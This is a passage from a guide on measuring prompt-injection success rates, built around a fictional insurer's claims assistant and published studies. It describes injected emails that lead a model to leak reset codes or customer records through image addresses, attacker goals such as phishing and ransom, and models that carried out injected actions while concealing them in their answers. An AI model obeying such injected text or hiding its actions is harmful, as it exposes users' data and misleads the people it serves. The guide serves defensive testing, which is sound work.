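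In Mu's second set, which excluded refusals, more than a third of the successes reported by the JailbreakBench method were false alarms. JADES, the best method on both sets, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores each one. It comes from the same work as one of the sets, but it also came first on the other. Its success supports giving a judge specific criteria instead of asking for one overall verdict.

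Judges can also miss successful attacks. In *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), an automated judge agreed with people on 89% of 600 examples but missed 23.6% of the attacks that had worked.

Those studies were about harmful content, and judges have done better when asked whether a model carried out a particular injected task. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tested attacks on assistants that operate a computer and used a majority vote among several judges. On 100 hand-labelled records, the vote was right 98% of the time about whether the assistant attempted the attacker's task and 95% of the time about whether it completed the task.

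In *PISmith* (2026), the judge matched two human readers on 196 of 200 answers. In the other four, it accepted a partial or ambiguous result as a success. The paper concludes that the false-positive rate is at most 2%, but it divides the four mistakes by all 200 answers. The correction requires the share of failed attacks that the judge counted as successes. If half of the 200 attacks had failed, that share would be 4%.

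The insurer should therefore test the judge on answers from its own assistant, under the attacks it plans to measure. A calibration set from another application is useful only if the judge makes the same errors in both applications, and the differences between these studies make that a risky assumption.

### The Spikee tutorial

Spikee is an open-source tool for prompt injection tests. WithSecure released it, and Reversec now develops it. Capitella's January 2025 tutorial, *Spikee*, demonstrates the tool on a small webmail application and includes sample files.

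The webmail application has a button that summarises the user's inbox. It joins the emails into one block of text, sends it to a model with a request for a summary and displays the answer. One email in the inbox contains a password reset code. The attacker sends another, written to make the model add an image to the summary with the code in the image's address.

Spikee builds its test set from separate lists of documents, attack techniques and instructions. Capitella used one instruction aimed at this theft, because running thousands of generic attacks would have been slow and expensive. Spikee inserted the instruction into an ordinary office email about a holiday. Combining 30 attack wordings with two ways of marking off the inserted text produced 60 entries.

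A short script sent each entry to the application together with two legitimate emails, one of which contained the code. Spikee then searched the summary for a fixed marker string. Anyone copying this method should check which part of the image address the marker covers, because if it covers only the beginning, an image with a made-up code would also count as a success.

The attack succeeded in 19 of the 60 entries (31.67%), which shows that the demonstration application is vulnerable. This rate averages 30 different wordings, and a real attacker could use the most effective one every time, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the chance that an attacker's email would work.

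Spikee also groups the results by technique. The "training" technique comes first with two successes in two entries, while "dan", a well-known kind of role-play, has none in six. These groups are far too small to rank, since 14 of the 15 have between two and six entries and the largest has ten. Even if every entry had the same 31.67% chance of success, there would be a 47% chance that at least one of the six groups with two entries scored 100%. The two ways of marking off the text had 30 entries each and succeeded 12 and 7 times, a difference that could also be due to chance.

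To find out which wordings are reliable, a tester could run each of the 60 entries 20 times. Repeating only the 19 successful ones would take fewer runs but could miss a reliable attack that happened to fail the first time.

### Spikee and other tools in 2026

The documentation for Spikee 0.9.4, Reversec Labs' *Simple Prompt Injection Kit for Evaluation and Exploitation*, describes several features that the tutorial did not use. Spikee can judge answers with text patterns or another model, attack over several messages and change an attack after it fails. It can also extract the successful entries for closer study, and it has a web interface.

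The "attempts" option is easy to misread because it repeats an entry only until it succeeds. With five attempts, an attack that works 20% of the time would appear successful in about 67% of cases. That figure is useful for estimating how often an attacker with five chances would succeed, but it isn't the attack success rate. To measure that rate, testers can leave the option at one and run the whole test set repeatedly.

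Three other open-source tools overlap with Spikee. Microsoft's PyRIT is a library for building attacks, including conversations in which another model writes the attacker's next message. NVIDIA's garak works like a vulnerability scanner and includes many ready-made attacks with matching detectors. Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, is a general framework for evaluating models, and testers supply the test cases and the scoring rule.

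| Tool | Main strength | Use in the insurer's test |
|---|---|---|
| Spikee | Inserting attacks into realistic documents | Producing the garage's emails |
| PyRIT | Attacks over many messages | Exploring the customer chat |
| garak | Broad coverage of known attacks | A first scan of the model |
| Inspect | Repeating each case and keeping every score | Running and recording the 300 trials |

Inspect is probably the best fit for this measurement because it can repeat each case a fixed number of times, whether or not it succeeds. No general tool comes with code to restore the insurer's claim file or check its database, so the testers have to write that code themselves, and it is the part most likely to contain mistakes.

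### Reading the transcripts

After the 300 trials, the testers sort the records by where each attack stopped and read them. They read every trial in which Brook's record entered the prompt, every trial in which the garage's email did not, and a random sample of the rest. These results are invented:

| Where the attack stopped | Trials | What the testers find | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The email did not enter the prompt | 24 | The search preferred newer letters | Send the email after the other letters |
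| The model did not request Brook's record | 218 | Many summaries warn about a strange instruction | Try more variants without an instruction |
| The model received the record but wrote no image containing the marker | 34 | Some summaries mention Brook in ordinary text | Check whether that text could reach the garage in a drafted reply |
| The image contained the marker but no request arrived | 3 | A line break damaged the address | Repeat with a shorter address |
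| The marker reached the server | 21 | Two variants account for 17 of the successes | Run those two again |

The overall success rate is 7%, but it differs greatly between variants. The two most successful variants together worked in 17 of 50 trials, while the other ten worked in 4 of 250. Both of the top two include a claim to be from the insurer's own staff. This claim may explain their success, which the testers can check by sending the same text with and without it.

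Brook's record entered the prompt in 58 trials, but the marker reached the server in only 21. Of the near misses, 34 produced no image containing the marker. Each of these still violates the insurer's objective about customer data, and testers who count only requests to the server would miss it. Some also suggest that data could leave through the email tool, which the original claim did not cover.

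Reading the trials can also reveal mistakes in the test. IMDA gives the example of an application that scores very low because the judge is faulty. If the testers find such a mistake, they correct the rule, apply it to all 300 saved trials and record the change. Correcting only the trials that look wrong would bias the result.

Testers need new trials to confirm an explanation they found by reading old ones. The two best variants may have done well partly by luck, so their success rate will probably fall somewhat when the testers run them again. The testers therefore keep the first 300 trials as a source of ideas and use only the new trials to estimate how well those two variants work.

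## Calculating success rates, repeated-attempt risk and uncertainty

Repairing the record search will not protect Adams's medical letter, which may already be in the prompt. The testers at the fictional insurer therefore measure the garage's attack on that letter separately. They write 20 variants of the email and run each one 10 times. The success criterion is the same as before, with Adams's marker in place of Brook's. The results are invented:

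| Variants | Result for each variant | Trials | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 of 10 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 4 of 10 | 10 | 4 |
| 17 | 0 of 10 | 170 | 0 |
| All 20 | | 200 | 24 |

This gives an attack success rate (ASR) of 12%:

ASR = successes / trials = 24 / 200 = 12%

Two of the 20 emails worked every time, one worked in four trials out of ten, and the other 17 never worked. The overall success rate of 12% depends on the mix of emails the testers happened to write, and no single email appears to work at that rate. Adding 20 useless emails would have halved the overall rate.

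Published attack success rates (ASRs) also need careful interpretation. *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) notes that studies may define the ASR differently, and that a high rate can hide a lack of variety among successful attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability depends on the attacks the threat model covers, the rule for judging success, and how the testers combine several attempts into one result.

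### A range for the true rate

Another 200 trials of the same emails would probably not produce exactly 24 successes. A confidence interval is a range for the true rate, computed from the trials. If testers repeated the study many times and computed an interval each time, a stated share of those intervals, usually 95%, would contain the true rate.

The simplest method takes the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The standard error measures how much a rate typically varies by chance between studies of the same size. Here it is 2.3 percentage points, which gives a range of 7.5% to 16.5%. The method fails on small samples. If a variant worked in all ten trials, the standard error is zero and the range runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this approximation for large samples, but *Don't Use the CLT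 in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against it when there are fewer than a few hundred data points. One of the paper's examples is a tool-use test with 20 questions.

The Wilson interval works better for small samples and for rates near 0% or 100%. With measured rate *p*, *n* trials and *z* = 1.96 for a 95% interval, it runs between these two values:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

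The formula includes every possible true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from that possible rate. For example, a true rate of 10% has a standard error of 2.1 points in 200 trials. A measured rate of 12% is less than one standard error away, so the interval includes 10%. A true rate of 20% has a standard error of 2.8 points. The measured rate is 2.8 standard errors away, so the interval excludes 20%.

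| Result | Measured rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 24 of 200 | 12% | 8.2% to 17.2% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 72% to 100% |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 28% |

Ten trials can distinguish an email that nearly always works from one that rarely does, but they can't do much more. The best result by technique in the Spikee tutorial was two successes in two entries, which would give an interval from 34% to 100%. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as many trials.

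The interval accounts for chance variation but not for a judge's errors. If those errors make the measured rate wrong, running more trials will narrow the interval without correcting the rate.

### Why 200 trials can tell little more than 20

The interval of 8.2% to 17.2% assumes 200 independent trials, each with the same chance of success. That assumption doesn't hold here, because the result of one trial of an email nearly always predicts the results of the other nine. The repeats therefore add very little information about how often emails of this sort work, and the effective sample size is closer to 20.

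To allow for this, the testers calculate one success rate per variant and then see how much those 20 rates differ:

standard error = standard deviation of the variant rates / √(number of variants)

The standard deviation is 31.4 points, so the standard error is 31.4 / √20 = 7.0 points, about three times as large as before. A sample of about 21 independent trials would have the same standard error. The Wilson formula with 21 trials and the same 12% gives an interval of about 4% to 32%. This correction is rough because only three variants worked at all, and one more or one fewer would change the result noticeably.

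Running the same 20 emails 100 times each would do little to improve the estimate of the average success rate across emails. If the rates stayed the same, the uncorrected interval would narrow to between 10.6% and 13.5%, but the testers would still have seen only 20 emails. They would need to test more variants to estimate that average precisely.

The wider interval also assumes that the 20 variants resemble a random sample of what a garage might write. The testers wrote them by hand, so no formula can extend the result to a more inventive attacker. If the insurer cared only about these exact 20 emails, the differences between them would add no uncertainty, and even the interval of 8.2% to 17.2% would be too wide. An interval is hard to interpret unless the report also states which attacks it covers.

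### The chance of at least one success

An attacker who fails can often try again. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. If every attempt has the same true success rate, *p*, and none affects another, it equals:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Testers don't know the true rate, so they have to estimate pass@k from their trials. Mark Chen and colleagues introduced a formula for this in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), where a success was a program that passed its tests. For *c* successes in *n* trials of one variant, the estimate is:

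pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the *n* trials, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. For the variant that worked in 4 of 10 trials, there are 120 ways to choose three trials, and 20 of them contain only failures. The estimated chance of at least one success in three attempts is therefore 1 − 20/120, or 83%.

Putting the measured 40% into the previous formula gives 78%, but Chen and colleagues found that this shortcut consistently underestimates pass@k. For example, suppose an attack's true success rate is 50%, so two attempts succeed at least once in 75% of cases. A tester who runs two trials will see no successes a quarter of the time, one success half the time, and two successes a quarter of the time. The shortcut turns these results into estimates of 0%, 75% and 100%, with a weighted average of 62.5%.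 Chen's formula turns them into 0%, 100% and 100%, with the correct weighted average of 75%.

*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states that the formula requires trials to be independent draws from the same prompt and *n* to be reasonably large compared with *k*. The second condition is a problem for the insurer's testers, because with ten trials and ten attempts the estimate can only be 0% if the variant never worked or 100% if it worked at least once. They would need many more trials to get a good estimate of a variant's chance of success over ten attempts.

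The testers can easily meet the first condition by restoring the claim file before every trial, but it is harder to meet in reality, where a garage's ten emails would accumulate in the same file. Repetition might make the attack less likely to succeed if the assistant treats the emails as suspicious, or more likely if it treats matching emails as confirmation. If ten attempts matter to the insurer's decision, the testers can also run sequences of ten emails without resetting the file between emails and count the sequences that succeed.

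### Three answers for ten attempts

Suppose the measured rates are exactly right, so two emails always work, one works 40% of the time and 17 never work. The chance of success within ten attempts still depends on how the attacker chooses emails from the list.

| Attempts | Calculation | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| All assumed to be alike and independent | 1 − 0.88^10 | 72% |
| One randomly chosen variant, sent ten times | (1 + 1 + (1 − 0.6^10)) / 20 | 15% |
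| Ten different variants, sent once each | 1 − (10 × 9)/(20 × 19) × (1 − 10/18 × 0.4) | 82% |

The 72% comes from assuming that every attempt has a 12% chance of success. That would be right for an attacker who picks an email at random each time and doesn't remember which ones have failed, but few attackers would work like that. Entering all 200 trials into Chen's formula as if they came from one variant gives 73% and has the same fault. *Beyond Pass@k* criticises a similar mistake in software testing, where people enter the number of test cases in the formula instead of the number of independent attempts.

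An attacker who picks one email at random and keeps sending it succeeds only 15% of the time. The outcome depends almost entirely on which email the attacker picks, because repeating a useless one does not make it work. Testers get the same figure by applying Chen's formula to each email variant and averaging the results. *HLS-Eval* (2025), a benchmark for chip design, uses this procedure for its own test cases.

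An attacker who tries ten different emails from the list of 20 succeeds 82% of the time. The chance that both reliable emails are in the unused half is only (10 × 9)/(20 × 19), or 24%, and even then the email that works 40% of the time may be among the ten tried. An attacker who had already found a reliable email, perhaps by practising on a similar assistant, would need only one attempt.

The 15% is the least reliable of the three figures because it assumes that the 17 emails that failed all ten times can never work. If each of them worked once in a hundred attempts on average, there would still be an 18% chance of all 170 trials failing. The chance of success with one randomly chosen email would then be 23% rather than 15%.

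Variation between attacks can reverse a comparison between two systems when attacks are repeated. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives a hypothetical example with two sets of three problems. If we treat the problems as attacks, those in the first set succeed 0.1%, 70% and 90% of the time, and those in the second 5%, 10% and 25%. The average success rates for one attempt are 53% and 13%, so the system facing the second set looks far safer. After 20 attempts at each attack, however, the averages are 67% and 84%, because one attack in the first set still almost never succeeds, while all three in the second set become likely to succeed.

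### Rates that hide the number of attempts

Some published comparisons mix one-attempt and many-attempt success rates without making this clear. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a study of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model answer harmful requests. The study tested two methods on Llama 2 13B, now an old model, and reported success rates of 31% for the established method and 89% for its own.

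The study generated one answer to each harmful request for the established method and 392 for its own, 8 under each of 49 sampling settings. A scoring model then chose which of the 392 to judge. A request with a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer on each attempt would get at least one in 392 attempts about 98% of the time. The new method may be better, but the two success rates can't show that because it had far more attempts.

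Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment, sending 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 models and generating 49 answers to each request under each setting. The success rate for one attempt stayed near 20% under most settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose with the temperature.

At higher temperatures, many of the requests that had often succeeded did so less often, while more of those that had almost never succeeded gained a small chance of success. These changes roughly cancelled out in the average success rate for one attempt, but a small chance becomes a large one over 49 attempts. An attack that works 2% of the time, for example, has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

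They also tested an attacker with no jailbreak method, sending 160 plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a very high temperature. 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. In an earlier study with about 50 attempts per request, the best jailbreak against the same model reached 88%, and many others stayed below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their rates are not strictly comparable. Some of the requests were also clearly harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Even so, a new attack should have to beat simple repetition.

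The insurer's report should therefore give the number of attempts next to every rate. The testers should also keep the result of every trial, because nobody can calculate the one-attempt rate from a record of only whether any attempt succeeded.

### Confirming the best variant

The insurer will ask how often the most effective of the 20 emails works. Two of them worked in all ten trials, but this may have been partly luck, as with the best variants in the earlier test, so 100% is probably too high an estimate for either.

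Picking the best result can greatly inflate the reported success rate. Suppose that each of the 20 emails really worked 12% of the time and was tried ten times. In 90% of such tests, at least one email would work three times or more. The testers would then report a "best variant" with a success rate of 30% or higher, although it was no better than the others.

That kind of luck can't explain ten successes in ten trials, but it could easily make an email that works 90% of the time look perfect. So the testers toss a coin to choose one of the two emails and run it in 50 fresh trials, keeping the success criterion, the system and the reset unchanged. It works in 46, a measured rate of 92% with a Wilson interval of 81% to 97%.

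As in the earlier test, they leave the original trials out of this figure. Adding those ten would give 56 of 60, or 93%. The difference is small here because the email is so reliable, but it would be larger for a variant they had picked after four lucky successes in ten trials.

A garage that sends a randomly chosen email from the list has a 12% chance of success, while a garage that knows the confirmed email has a chance of about 92%. The 92% figure is the better guide to the danger because an attacker can use the best email every time. The 12% figure is mainly a crude guide to how difficult it might be for an attacker to find such an email without help.

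### Matching the metric to the attacker

The right figure depends on how many chances the attacker gets and how many targets they have.

| Attacker's position | Figure to report | Case at the invented insurer |
|---|---|---|
| One chance at one target | ASR of the variant the attacker would use | A handler will open one summary of Adams's claim before closing it |
| Many chances at one target | Pass@k for a realistic number of attempts | A customer keeps rewording a request in the chat |
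| One chance at each of many targets | Expected number of victims | A fraudster sends the insurer an email about each of 1,000 claims |

usd AG makes a similar distinction. It considers the ASR particularly relevant when an attack targets other users, because the attack must then succeed with near-absolute certainty at the moment the victim interacts with it. The firm recommends pass@k for severe technical weaknesses where the attacker can make many attempts, such as using the model's output to break into another system. That recommendation makes sense, since one success may be all the attacker needs to get in.

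The claim about other users is too strong. It holds for an attacker who wants to reach one particular person and has only one chance. But many attackers don't care who the victim is. If an attack works 5% of the time and reaches 1,000 people, the expected number of victims is:

1,000 × 0.05 = 50

An attack that exposed 50 of an insurer's customers would be serious even if most attempts failed. At a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who made 1,000 attempts could still expect one victim on average, and would have a 63% chance of at least one if the attempts were independent. Some attackers can also email the same person repeatedly, and pass@k then applies to attacks on other users too.

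The expected number of victims doesn't show how much the total could vary. If each of the 1,000 attempts independently has a 5% chance of success, the number of victims will usually fall between about 36 and 64. But if the attacker picks one of 20 emails at random and sends it to everybody, and one of the 20 always works while the others never do, there is a 95% chance of no victims and a 5% chance of 1,000. The expected number is 50 in both cases, but the insurer would prepare very differently for them.

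Monitoring limits how useful repeated attempts are. In an invented example, each attempt works 5% of the time, and each failure has a 20% chance of triggering an alert that gets the attacker blocked. An attacker who continued until success or a block would succeed in 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.20), or 21%, of cases. Without the alerts, the attacker would eventually succeed. The assumed number of attempts should therefore be based on the application's real limits and alerts. A round number such as 10 or 100 makes models easy to compare but may be unrealistic for an attacker targeting the insurer.

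### CAISI's repeated attempts

A US government experiment shows how much repetition can matter. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tested the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024, now an old model, as an assistant in the AgentDojo test suite. CAISI published the results in January 2025 in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*.

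The attacker had five goals: to send a harmless email to an untrusted recipient, download and run a malicious program, send out a two-factor login code, send personalised phishing emails to everyone the user was meeting that day, and steal and delete the user's five largest files before sending a ransom demand. With one attempt, the average success rate across the five was 57%. CAISI then attempted each attack 25 times, and the average share of attacks that succeeded at least once rose to 80%.

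If every attack had worked 57% of the time on every attempt, ten attempts would have given a 99.98% chance of success. The average after 25 attempts was only 80%, so the attacks must have differed greatly. Some must have worked often, while others still failed after 25 attempts. The insurer's 20 emails followed the same pattern. Because attacks can differ this much, an average one-attempt rate is not a sound basis for calculating the risk over 25 attempts.

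An average success rate also gives all five goals the same weight, although they differ in how much harm they do. CAISI notes that stealing the files had a low success rate but would be far more serious than sending a harmless email, while the malicious program succeeded often and was very dangerous. The experiment is weak evidence of how often current models would fail, but the reasons for reporting several attempts and separate goals do not depend on the model's age.

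### Newer results from developers and independent testers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, gives success rates for one attempt and for up to 15 attempts on a set of indirect prompt injections. The security company Gray Swan built the set with Anthropic, other developers and two government institutes. The set has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. People found the attacks in a competition, and the organisers selected these because they worked against several models.

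| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts | 15 attempts if all were alike and independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | about 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | about 7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | about 38% |

The last column is calculated from the rounded one-attempt rates. The measured figure is lower in every row, most clearly for GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably because successes are concentrated in some scenarios. The table still shows that a rate of 0.2% can rise tenfold within 15 attempts. The figures come from a developer comparing its own model with a competitor's, and the test conditions were not identical. Anthropic tested its models without extra safeguards, while the other companies' public services may have included some.

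Another test in the same document shows how concentrated successes can be. An automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where Claude Opus 5 operated a computer. When the model reasoned before acting, 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15. All of them were in one scenario, where the success rate was therefore about 7.5%. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would probably have succeeded in about nine of the 14.

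The choice of metric can change a ranking, as the results for the older Claude Opus 4.8 show. Without extra safeguards, 7.14% of attempts succeeded when the model reasoned first and 6.21% when it did not, so the model appeared slightly less secure with reasoning. But the attacker broke seven of the 14 scenarios with reasoning and nine without it, so by that measure the model appeared more secure with reasoning. With so few scenarios, neither difference is good evidence that reasoning helps or hurts.

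Anthropic describes its test as deliberately generous to the attacker, who could practise on the test scenarios and make many attempts. Real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and repeated failures may expose them. The scenario count is therefore a cautious measure for an ordinary deployment, but less so for a public chatbot that anyone can question repeatedly without raising an alarm.

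Earlier Claude models had much higher rates. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reported success rates on a different Gray Swan benchmark of 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rate for 100 attempts would have been 99%. According to VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 through a graphical interface had a 17.8% success rate for one attempt. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

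Those last two percentages equal 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, the number Anthropic used in its July test. If the earlier test also used 14, the whole apparent benefit of the safeguards comes from three scenarios. Each scenario would change the result by seven points, so the decimal places imply far more precision than the test could provide.

Most developers have published less. In a comparison of safety documents from around mid-2026, VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported prompt injection results at several attempt counts, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5. It found no such breakdown from Google or Meta.

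Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes independent safety results for AI models, with reports as recent as November 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which retells a TechCrunch article, gives the attack success rates for prompt injection within 15 attacks. The rates were lowest for two Google models, Gemini 4 Argon (2.3%) and Gemini 4 Carbon (2.5%), and highest for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (94.3%).

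UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, based on the same article, specifies that these were 15 different attacks. The scores are therefore closer to the insurer's case of ten different emails than to one email sent ten times. Elsewhere in the tracker, Gray Swan's scores for chemical and biological misuse give the chance of a break within one attempt, so a 5% score there and a 5% score for prompt injection represent very different levels of resistance.

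## What a low measured success rate does and does not show

The fictional insurer's claims assistant leaked Adams's marker in 92% of trials with one of the testers' emails. If the testers had written only the 17 emails that never worked, they would have seen no successes in 170 trials, with a 95% Wilson interval of 0% to 2.2%, and the insurer might have decided that the assistant was safe enough.

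An attack success rate measures how often particular attacks succeeded against an application in a particular state, so it varies with the skill and effort behind those attacks. A low rate may mean that the application is hard to attack or that nobody attacked it well, and it isn't possible to tell which from the rate alone.

### The same model at 11% and 81%

CAISI's January 2025 experiment, which also produced the figures for 25 repeated attempts, shows how large the effect of better attacks can be. The AgentDojo test suite, from ETH Zurich, simulates an assistant in four environments: Workspace (email, calendar and files), Travel, Slack and Banking. It combines ordinary user tasks with attackers' goals in more than 900 ways. In each test, the assistant comes across attack text while working on the user's task. The text appears where outside content normally would, such as in the body of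 an email.

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted AgentDojo's attacks better than most models at the time. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and red teamers from the UK AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks specifically for it. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the Workspace user tasks and tested them on held-out tasks, so they could not tailor an attack to the test tasks. The strongest new attack succeeded against the same model 81% of the time.

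The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which the red teamers had not used to develop them. Similarly, a garage attacking the insurer may not need to know exactly what a handler will ask.

Success also differed greatly between the attacker's goals. Besides fixing bugs in AgentDojo's existing scenarios, CAISI added some of these goals, including the malicious program, because AgentDojo did not cover them. A low success rate on a test suite is no evidence about harms that the suite leaves out.

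### Newer models and published defences

Models have since become much better at resisting old attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran AgentDojo's standard attack against GPT-5 Mini, and it never worked. An automated search that revises the attack in response to the model's behaviour then found a working attack in 75% of the scenarios.

They tested 12 published defences in all. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks raised the rate above 90% for most of the defences. These are some of the results on AgentDojo:

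| System under test | Standard attack | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 30% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard, a filter for injections | 0% | 71% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B, a model trained to resist injections | 5% | 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% |
| GPT-5 Mini with a prompt that marks trusted text | 0% | 47% |

The columns measure slightly different things. The standard attack is one fixed text, while the search had up to 800 queries per scenario and needed only one success. Some of the gap therefore comes from the number of attempts, and a fairer comparison would also repeat the fixed text many times. But the search typically needed only 13 or 14 queries to break the undefended Gemini and Llama models, so repetition probably explains little of the gap for those models.

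Nasr and colleagues left out defences in which the assistant plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. In most of their scenarios, an injection could not change such a plan, so the attack would always fail. These designs suit fewer tasks, but they show why the reason for a low rate matters. The repair to the insurer's record search will likewise work no matter what the garage writes. But if the rate is low only because the model usually ignores the garage's email, a better-crafted email may raise it.

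A defence can also lower the attack success rate by making the assistant less useful. With one of the filters, Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 39% of ordinary tasks, down from 74%, and the adaptive search still succeeded in 90% of scenarios.

Researchers have started to build defences with adaptive attackers in mind. *CoDeL* (September 2026) presents one and cites two others from August. But *AutoPI* (November 2026) still includes the warning about fixed tests, and cites another study in which adaptive attacks succeeded more than half the time against all eight defences tested.

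### How much depends on the attacker

Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, measured how much the attacker affects the success rate. They had one language model write and revise attacks on another, then changed only the attacking model. Attacks designed to work across many tasks succeeded against GPT-5 in 0.4% of trials when GPT-5 Mini was the attacker and in 4.7% when GPT-5 was. A tester who used only GPT-5 Mini would have measured about one-twelfth of the success rate that GPT-5 achieved against the same target.

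Attacking models also sometimes refuse to help. In an early version of the setup, about 47% of failed searches with GPT-5 Mini ended with an empty text or a refusal, and a few attack texts even included a warning to the target that they were malicious. Changes to the setup reduced the 47% share to about 23%. Testers who use an automated attacker should read a sample of its output, or they may credit the application with resisting attacks that the attacker never made.

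The 4.7% comes from 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal. For each pair, Hofer and colleagues tested the results of four separate searches six times each, for a total of 1,920 trials. At least one trial succeeded for 30% of the pairs. The attacks never worked against GPT-5 in the Travel environment, which the attacker had not practised on. CAISI's new attacks did carry over to unfamiliar environments, so testers can't assume that attacks will carry over or that they won't.

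Practising on a cheaper model can also mislead. Another method produced attacks that worked on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, but the same texts succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The insurer's testers therefore need to attack the model the assistant uses.

Human attackers differ at least as much. In a competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, people attacked the same task with and without a defence that marks trusted text. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 43.7% with it. This is more likely to be because different people attacked the two versions, or because some had practised on one before trying the other, than because the defence helped the attackers that much.

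### The 2026 competition

Gray Swan also held a three-week public competition in which people attacked AI assistants through indirect prompt injection. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The scenarios covered assistants that use tools, write code or operate a computer. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

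The insurer can't compare these rates with its own 12% or 92%, because the competition divided successes by all attempts, including drafts that participants tried out but never submitted for judging. Dividing by only the 67,634 submitted attempts would give an overall rate of 12.8% instead of 3.2%.

The participants ranged from beginners to experts and could choose which models and scenarios to spend time on. They saw the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew which action the model had to take. A dishonest garage would not have this information. The organisers asked providers to switch off their additional filters, and most models ran without extended reasoning. Some of these conditions raise the success rate and others lower it, so no simple correction would make it comparable with the insurer's rate.

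The results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how many different figures one competition can produce for one model:

| What the figure counts | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| Successes among all attempts | 0.5% |
| Successes when the organisers reran 2,679 attacks that had worked on at least one model | 2.5% |
| Scenarios in which at least one attack succeeded | 13 of 37 (35%) |
| Successes when the organisers reran attacks that had already broken this model | 50% or more |

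The rates cover 37 of the 41 scenarios because the organisers excluded four introductory ones. Dziemian and colleagues describe the rates as an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks because the attackers had so much information. That is a reasonable way to account for the attackers' information, but the average includes many poor attempts. Someone with a proven attack on Claude Opus 4.5 can expect to succeed far more often than 0.5% of the time.

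Gray Swan's own summary, *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), warns that an assistant may process thousands of outside inputs a day, so even a 0.5% success rate is a serious risk at scale. This is a fair point for an application that receives many attacks. But most of an insurer's emails are harmless, so multiplying 0.5% by all of them would greatly exaggerate the number of successful attacks. Gray Swan also has an interest in the warning because it sells red-teaming tools.

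### What the concealment criterion adds

In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. Code checked the action, and a language model judged the answer. Judging the answer helps measure whether a user reading it could have noticed the action, which a simple state check misses.

Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts. In about 53% of those cases, its answer also met the concealment criterion, which gives the reported rate of 8.5%. Without that criterion, the rate for the same attempts would have been almost twice as high. For Claude Opus 4.5, only about 24% of the harmful actions met the criterion, so dropping it would have raised the rate about fourfold, to roughly 2%.

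Whether an attack must stay hidden to count as a success depends on the harm. When a handler opens the invented assistant's summary, the browser sends Adams's data immediately. A warning in the same summary comes too late, so the testers were right to count those trials as successes. For a drafted email that a handler must approve, a visible warning could prevent the harm. Recording the action and the concealment separately lets the insurer use the figure that fits each harm.

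The organisers based the judge's pass mark for concealment, a score above 7 out of 10, on experience with earlier competitions and did not tune it on this data. A different pass mark would have produced different rates.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues say that a comparison of two success rates is meaningful only if the rates estimate quantities worth comparing and each is a valid measurement of its quantity. They liken the usual mistake to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. More patients would make both figures more precise, but the comparison would still be unfair.

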